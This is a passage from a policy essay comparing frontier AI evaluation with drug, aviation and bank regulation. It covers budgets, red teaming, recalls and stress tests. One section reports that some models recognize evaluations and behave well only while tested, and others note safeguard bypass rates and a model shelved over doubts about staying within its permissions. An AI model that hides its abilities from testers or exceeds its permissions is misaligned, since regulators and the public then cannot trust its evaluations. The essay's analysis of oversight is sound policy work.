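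Federally funded research centers fall between the two. They are private or university organizations that work mainly for a government sponsor. The Federation of American Scientists suggests several that could check the classified American process, including the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory and centers run by MITRE. They already have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Because their agreements restrict outside work, they do not depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

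However, research centers depend on the government. If officials wanted a convenient result, a center could resist more easily than three CAISI employees working in the White House, but its sponsor would still control its contracts. It would also need time for its checks, and a 30-day review allows little. And a center that is good at cybersecurity may know little about biological weapons.

The most credible arrangement would probably combine a public body, research centers and private auditors. The public body would set the standard, demand the evidence and sign the finding, because only a government can compel a company to cooperate. Research centers could run or check the classified tests, and private auditors could examine company procedures and repeat the routine tests. This would cost more than a single team, but a developer or politician who wanted to change the finding would have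 to influence several organizations with different funders.

### What each level of resources could support

The budgets below come from the published estimates. The match between budgets and claims is a rough judgment, and it assumes that the agency reports its results honestly:

| Resources | Strongest claim |
|---|---|
| $10 million to $15 million a year, voluntary access for up to 30 days and an unpublished standard, as at CAISI in 2026 | "This model can do these dangerous things." If testers find nothing, they can claim very little. |
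| About $26 million a year, several weeks per model, versions without safeguards, and published methods | "We did not find these abilities using these methods and this token budget." |
| About $84 million a year, months of work with each developer, a legal right to its records and a published pass mark | "We reproduced the main evidence, and this version met the standard for these dangers on its release date." |
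| $155 million or more a year, a secure facility, full access to models and training records, continuous monitoring and the power to stop a release | "This model still meets the standard, and we would probably have noticed if the developer were hiding a major training run." |
| More than any of these proposals offers | "This model is safe, whatever people do with it." |

According to IFP, the administration's fiscal year 2027 budget request includes $27 million for CAISI, which is about enough to pay for what the second row lists. The third row would also require an act of Congress, because funding alone would not give CAISI a right to a company's records.

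## Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Congress could give an AI agency the FDA's budget and powers, but these would help only if the FDA's methods suit AI models. Several prominent people think they do. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that developers should release models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton made a similar proposal in October, as Shibu (2026) reported in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the FAA as a model. He wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release, according to BeInCrypto's *Dario Amodei Demands Power to Block Unsafe AI*.

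### The doubts about an FDA for AI

Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who studied the FDA's deadlines, is more cautious. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define "approval regulation" as a system in which a regulator makes a firm test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm can go ahead. As in Carpenter's earlier model, the regulator's veto gives firms a reason to test carefully. Drug companies also have a reason to stay on good terms with the FDA, because they will need its approval for their next drug.

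This works for drugs because the FDA knows what the product is, who makes it, which harms to look for and whether a trial has taken place. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that a regulator of frontier AI would know all of this. An application for a new drug concerns one molecule, so data from thousands of patients all describe the same thing. An AI model is less fixed, because a customer can change what it can do by retraining it or connecting it to other software.

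The possible harms from AI are also much less certain than those from drugs. Drug reviewers usually know what might go wrong and can estimate how often it will. With AI, people may be able to identify a danger but not estimate its probability, and some dangers may not have occurred to anyone yet.

Finally, most drug side effects hurt the people who take the drug, but someone who uses an AI model to attack a power grid hurts people who have never used the model. A country with strict rules is also exposed to models from countries without them. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think that international agreement on standards matters far more for AI than for drugs.

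Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval regulation for AI. American drug law began in 1906 with a power to remove bad products after sale. Regulators gained the power to block drugs before sale three decades later, after scientific advances and several crises. AI regulators could also start with lighter rules and learn from them. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that this approach is risky, because the first severe AI disaster might be very hard to recover from.

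### Evidence that would not otherwise exist

The strongest argument for borrowing from the FDA is that a required review makes companies produce evidence. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. A drug company would rarely spend $100 million on a trial that might show its product to be useless if it could sell the product without one. An AI developer has much the same reason to avoid a careful study of how much its model helps a novice attacker, because the study costs money and a bad result would only embarrass the company.

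Fines give a company less reason to do such studies than the threat of having its product kept off the market. For a large AI developer, the EU's maximum fine equals about 11 days of sales. Keeping the developer's main product off the market for several months would cost it far more.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts, recommends requiring developers to prove their models safe before release. Since nobody yet knows exactly what to require, the regulator would begin with light approval requirements and strong disclosure rules, then tighten the requirements as it learned more.

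The AI Now Institute thinks FDA-style review fits specific applications better than the general models behind them. If a hospital wants software that reads X-rays, reviewers can compare its answers with doctors' and check whether it helps patients. For a general model, it may be impossible to list the harms in advance. The Ada Lovelace Institute agrees that some risks appear only in particular uses, but argues that by the time they do, a dangerous model may already have spread. This argument is stronger for the dangers that governments now test for, because people planning a cyberattack will not submit their plans for review.

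Another objection is that officials could abuse a veto. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that an FDA for AI would probably punish companies that the government dislikes. The June export controls on Anthropic's models make this a reasonable worry, since officials never published a standard that the models had failed. But officials imposed those controls without an approval system. A law that required published criteria and written reasons might make favoritism easier to spot, though the FDA's priority vouchers show that such a law wouldn't prevent it.

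### A product that keeps changing

A drug that the FDA approved in 2026 will be the same molecule in 2036, but Anthropic's Fable 5 became a different product within weeks. When Anthropic restored the model after the June export controls, its updated safeguards sent some cybersecurity questions to a less capable model. A model's abilities can also change with the tools it has and, as AISI's study of token budgets showed, with the computing power it uses.

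Testers cannot check every version of an AI model. If customers can switch each of ten tools on or off, one model has 1,024 possible configurations, and retraining adds more. Regulators also have to decide which models to cover. A 2023 US executive order set the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations during training, which excluded every model then in use, according to the AI Now Institute. The White House has not published the threshold for its 2026 framework.

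Other regulators also deal with products that change. The FAA approves an aircraft design and then reviews significant changes to it. The FDA lets makers of AI medical devices describe future updates in their original application and then make those updates without applying again. AI testers could similarly approve a model with a stated set of tools. They could also test fewer combinations of models, tools and safeguards by choosing the most dangerous plausible setup, with no safeguards, good tools and a large token budget. If a model can't carry out an attack under those conditions, it probably can't do so with fewer tools and a smaller token budget.

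Even with this approach, the most dangerous combination may be one that nobody has thought of, and a small change can matter more than it seems to, as it did when Boeing connected an old sensor to MCAS. The FDA has not solved the problem either. According to DHInsights, it was asking for public comments until October 2026 on what to do if a company cannot specify the future changes to a generative AI tool. It also asked whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for better monitoring afterwards.

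### From a test score to actual harm

Drug reviewers can often turn a test result into an estimate of harm. For example, if a drug damages a patient's liver badly enough to cause jaundice, the patient has roughly a 10% chance of dying or needing a transplant. Doctors call this Hy's law. If two out of 2,000 people in a trial have this reaction, reviewers can expect about one in 10,000 users to die or need a transplant, even if nobody in the trial died. Aircraft engineers can make similar estimates from failure rates and fault trees, and they have decades of crash data.

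AI testers have no such rule. Benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, calls this problem an "evaluation gap".

Suppose testers find that a model can complete a certain attack between 10% and 50% of the time. The number of real attacks also depends on how many people try and how many get past the safeguards, which the test did not measure:

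| | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| People who try to use the model for an attack in a year | 200 | 2,000 |
| Share who get past the safeguards | 5% | 50% |
| Share of those attacks that succeed | 10% | 50% |
| Successful attacks | 1 | 500 |

The test narrowed the estimated success rate to a fivefold range, but the estimate of harm still covers a 500-fold range. The table also leaves out how much damage each attack does and how many of the attackers would have succeeded without the model.

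Regulators sometimes approve products without a complete theory of failure, as the FAA does with flight software. An AI regulator could likewise judge how carefully a company developed its model, though decades of safe flying support the FAA's approach. Incident reports could also narrow the guesses in the table, at least for common and fairly minor misuse. But for catastrophes, a regulator would have to act long before it had enough cases to estimate a rate.

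### Users who look for weaknesses

The patients in a good drug trial resemble the patients who will take the drug later, and neither group is trying to make the drug cause harm, so a trial with no cases of a side effect in 3,000 patients is useful evidence about the next million. Criminals who misuse an AI model, however, will keep changing their approach until something works.

A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* found that sophisticated attackers could get past models' safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed only about 7% of the time, so a tester who tried once would usually find that the safeguards held, but an attacker who tried 50 times would have about a 97% chance of getting through at least once. In practice, attackers also learn from their failures and share what worked, which no random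 sample of ordinary users would reveal.

Opioids have posed this problem for drug regulators. The label the FDA approved for OxyContin in 1995 suggested that the tablet's slow release would make abuse less likely. People soon learned to crush the tablets and get the whole dose at once. The FDA now expects companies that claim an opioid resists abuse to let laboratories try to defeat its protections. AI testers do much the same in "red teaming", in which they act as attackers. This is better than sampling ordinary users, but a team with 30 days may not find what thousands of people will find in a year.

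Even after a drug is approved, doctors decide who gets a prescription, and insurers can refuse to pay for a treatment they think is useless. The AI Now Institute points out that few people have a comparable duty to protect those an AI model might harm. A developer can partly make up for this by offering its most capable model only to customers it has checked. Access to Mythos 5 worked a little like a prescription in late June, when only approved organizations could use it. But this safeguard fails if someone steals a customer's account or if another company offers a similar model to anyone.

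### Models that recognize a test

Unlike drugs, some AI models can now distinguish an evaluation from ordinary use and change their behavior in response, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The legal blog barnoldlaw (2026) quotes the report's warning that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release.

Suppose a test would catch 60% of dangerous models if they behaved normally, but half of those models recognize the test and behave well throughout. The detection rate falls to 30%. Repeating the test does not help with a model that recognizes it every time.

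Car regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to reduce their emissions when they detected a laboratory test. Researchers exposed this by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. AI developers can likewise monitor how a model behaves in real use, and testers with enough access can study its internal workings as well as its answers. Monitoring happens after release, so it can limit the harm from wrongly clearing a model but cannot prevent the mistake. It also works only if regulators can see the results, which the developer holds.

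### Harm before release

A failed drug usually stays in a company's freezer, where it is unlikely to hurt anyone. An unreleased AI model can still cause trouble, because employees may use it, thieves may copy it, and it may act unexpectedly during a test. Testing can also do harm, as AISI's did in 2026. *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported in October that OpenAI had shelved its latest model after tests raised doubts about whether it would follow instructions and stay within its permissions. Shelving the model protected the public from the risks of ordinary use, but OpenAI still had to keep it secure.

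This is a good reason to copy more than the last step of drug approval. The FDA steps in years earlier, when a company wants to give a new drug to its first human volunteers. An AI regulator could similarly require a check before the developer's own staff start using a model for everyday work. In November, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposed a waiting period that would start at ten days and might eventually rise to 90. The developer would file a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor and could use that version only for safety tests until the period ended. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would also bring the development of frontier AI under federal oversight.

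Before a regulator could test a model, it would have to know that the model existed. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that data center operators could report very large training runs, because these need so much computing power. This reporting would not catch a company that makes an existing model more dangerous with a small amount of extra training.

### Recalling a model

Hoque argues in *You can't recall AI like a defective drug* that governance borrowed from the drug industry does not work for technology. The title is wrong about models that run only on the developer's computers, because the developer can cut off access to them. On June 12, according to Willison (2026), Anthropic received a US government order to suspend foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it responded by cutting off all customers. A drug recall takes much longer because the product is already in pharmacies and people's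 homes.

A recall this fast can also be a mistake. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the model's safeguards, and that other public models could do the same things. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* criticized the government for acting without a clear, binding process. Foreign governments that used Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems also lost access to it.

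Hoque's title is right about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer cannot get the copies back, and users with technical skill can remove the safeguards, as Intelligibberish's *700 Million Weekly Users, 30 Countries, and a Warning* (2026) notes in its summary of the International AI Safety Report. The 2025 update to the report put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap persists, blocking a closed model may delay public access to its abilities by less than a year, unless the rules also cover open models. American regulators would find it much harder to block downloads of a foreign model than to stop a foreign drug at the border.

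A delay can still be valuable if companies use the time to fix the weaknesses the model has found. Nobody can reverse the release of a model's weights, so there is a strong case for requiring more evidence before a developer releases them than before it offers the same model through its own website.

### Short-lived products and cheap tests

AI models often last only 10 to 15 months, according to Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, which argues that delaying a frontier model could do even more harm than delaying a medical treatment. The claim about harm is hard to establish, but the point about time is sound. A drug can stay on the market for decades, but if a model would stay competitive for 12 months after the developer finished it, a ten-month review would leave only two months to sell it.

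The FDA has a faster way to handle products that change often. Flu vaccines get new strains almost every year, and the FDA approves the updated versions without another large trial because the manufacturer still uses a process the agency has already reviewed. Reviewing an AI developer's methods between releases would work similarly. But regulators understand well how a new strain changes a flu vaccine. A new AI model may have abilities the previous one lacked, so testers can't assume that the old results still apply.

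Testing an AI model is also easier than testing a drug in several ways. One is that many copies of a model can be tested at once. If a test required 3,000 runs of six hours each, doing them one after another would take just over two years, but 300 copies running at once would finish in 60 hours. A drug company can recruit more patients, but it can't speed up a disease that takes two years to progress.

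Testers can also rerun a task and change only one thing, such as a tool or a safeguard, whereas a patient cannot repeat the same illness with a placebo. AISI, for example, varied the token budget on the same tasks. If a new danger comes to light, testers can check a saved copy of the model for it. Software can score many of the results, and a second laboratory can repeat the work for a tiny fraction of the cost of a second pivotal trial.

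Many AI tests therefore probably don't need ten months, but people still have to design good tasks, investigate strange results and decide what they mean.

### Are bank stress tests a closer model?

Carpenter and Ezell compare AI red teaming to bank stress testing because both are ways to examine what could happen under bad conditions. The AI Now Institute suggests that financial regulation may suit general AI models better than drug regulation does. When many companies build products on one model, a flaw in it can affect all of them at once, much as the failure of a large bank can damage the banks that lent to it.

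Stress tests are also attractive because the Fed repeats them regularly and uses the results to adjust a requirement instead of simply passing or failing a bank. An AI regulator could test each leading model against the same imaginary attackers, such as an amateur with $100, a criminal gang with $100,000 and a government with $10 million. If a model substantially helped only the government attacker, the developer might be free to release it to everyone. If it helped the gang, the developer might have to check its customers' identities. If it gave the amateur a dangerous ability, the developer might have to keep the model to itself.

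A yearly test would be too infrequent for models that last 10 to 15 months, so the regulator would have to test more often and after major updates. The regulator would also need much better information than AI testers have now. Carpenter and Ezell note that the Fed publishes hundreds of indicators on each bank, and that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes putting independent examiners inside AI companies, an idea taken partly from the oversight of large banks.

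Another model from finance is FINRA, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said in July 2026 that the government and the AI industry might soon agree on something similar. Such a body could probably hire faster and pay better than a government agency. But it would depend on the companies it regulated for funding, and because there are only a handful of frontier developers, each would have far more influence over it than a typical stockbroker has over FINRA.

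Stress tests also share one of AI testing's main weaknesses, since they cover only the scenarios that somebody chose. The bank Dexia passed a test that left out a government default. An AI model could likewise pass if testers omitted the attack it was best at.

Banks have some protection if their regulator chooses the wrong scenario, because capital absorbs losses whatever causes them. A bank that holds an extra $8 billion against a recession can use the same money to survive a fraud that no scenario included. AI safeguards are much more specific. A filter that blocks questions about biological viruses does nothing to stop a cyberattack, so if an AI regulator chose the wrong scenario, there would be no general reserve to limit the damage.
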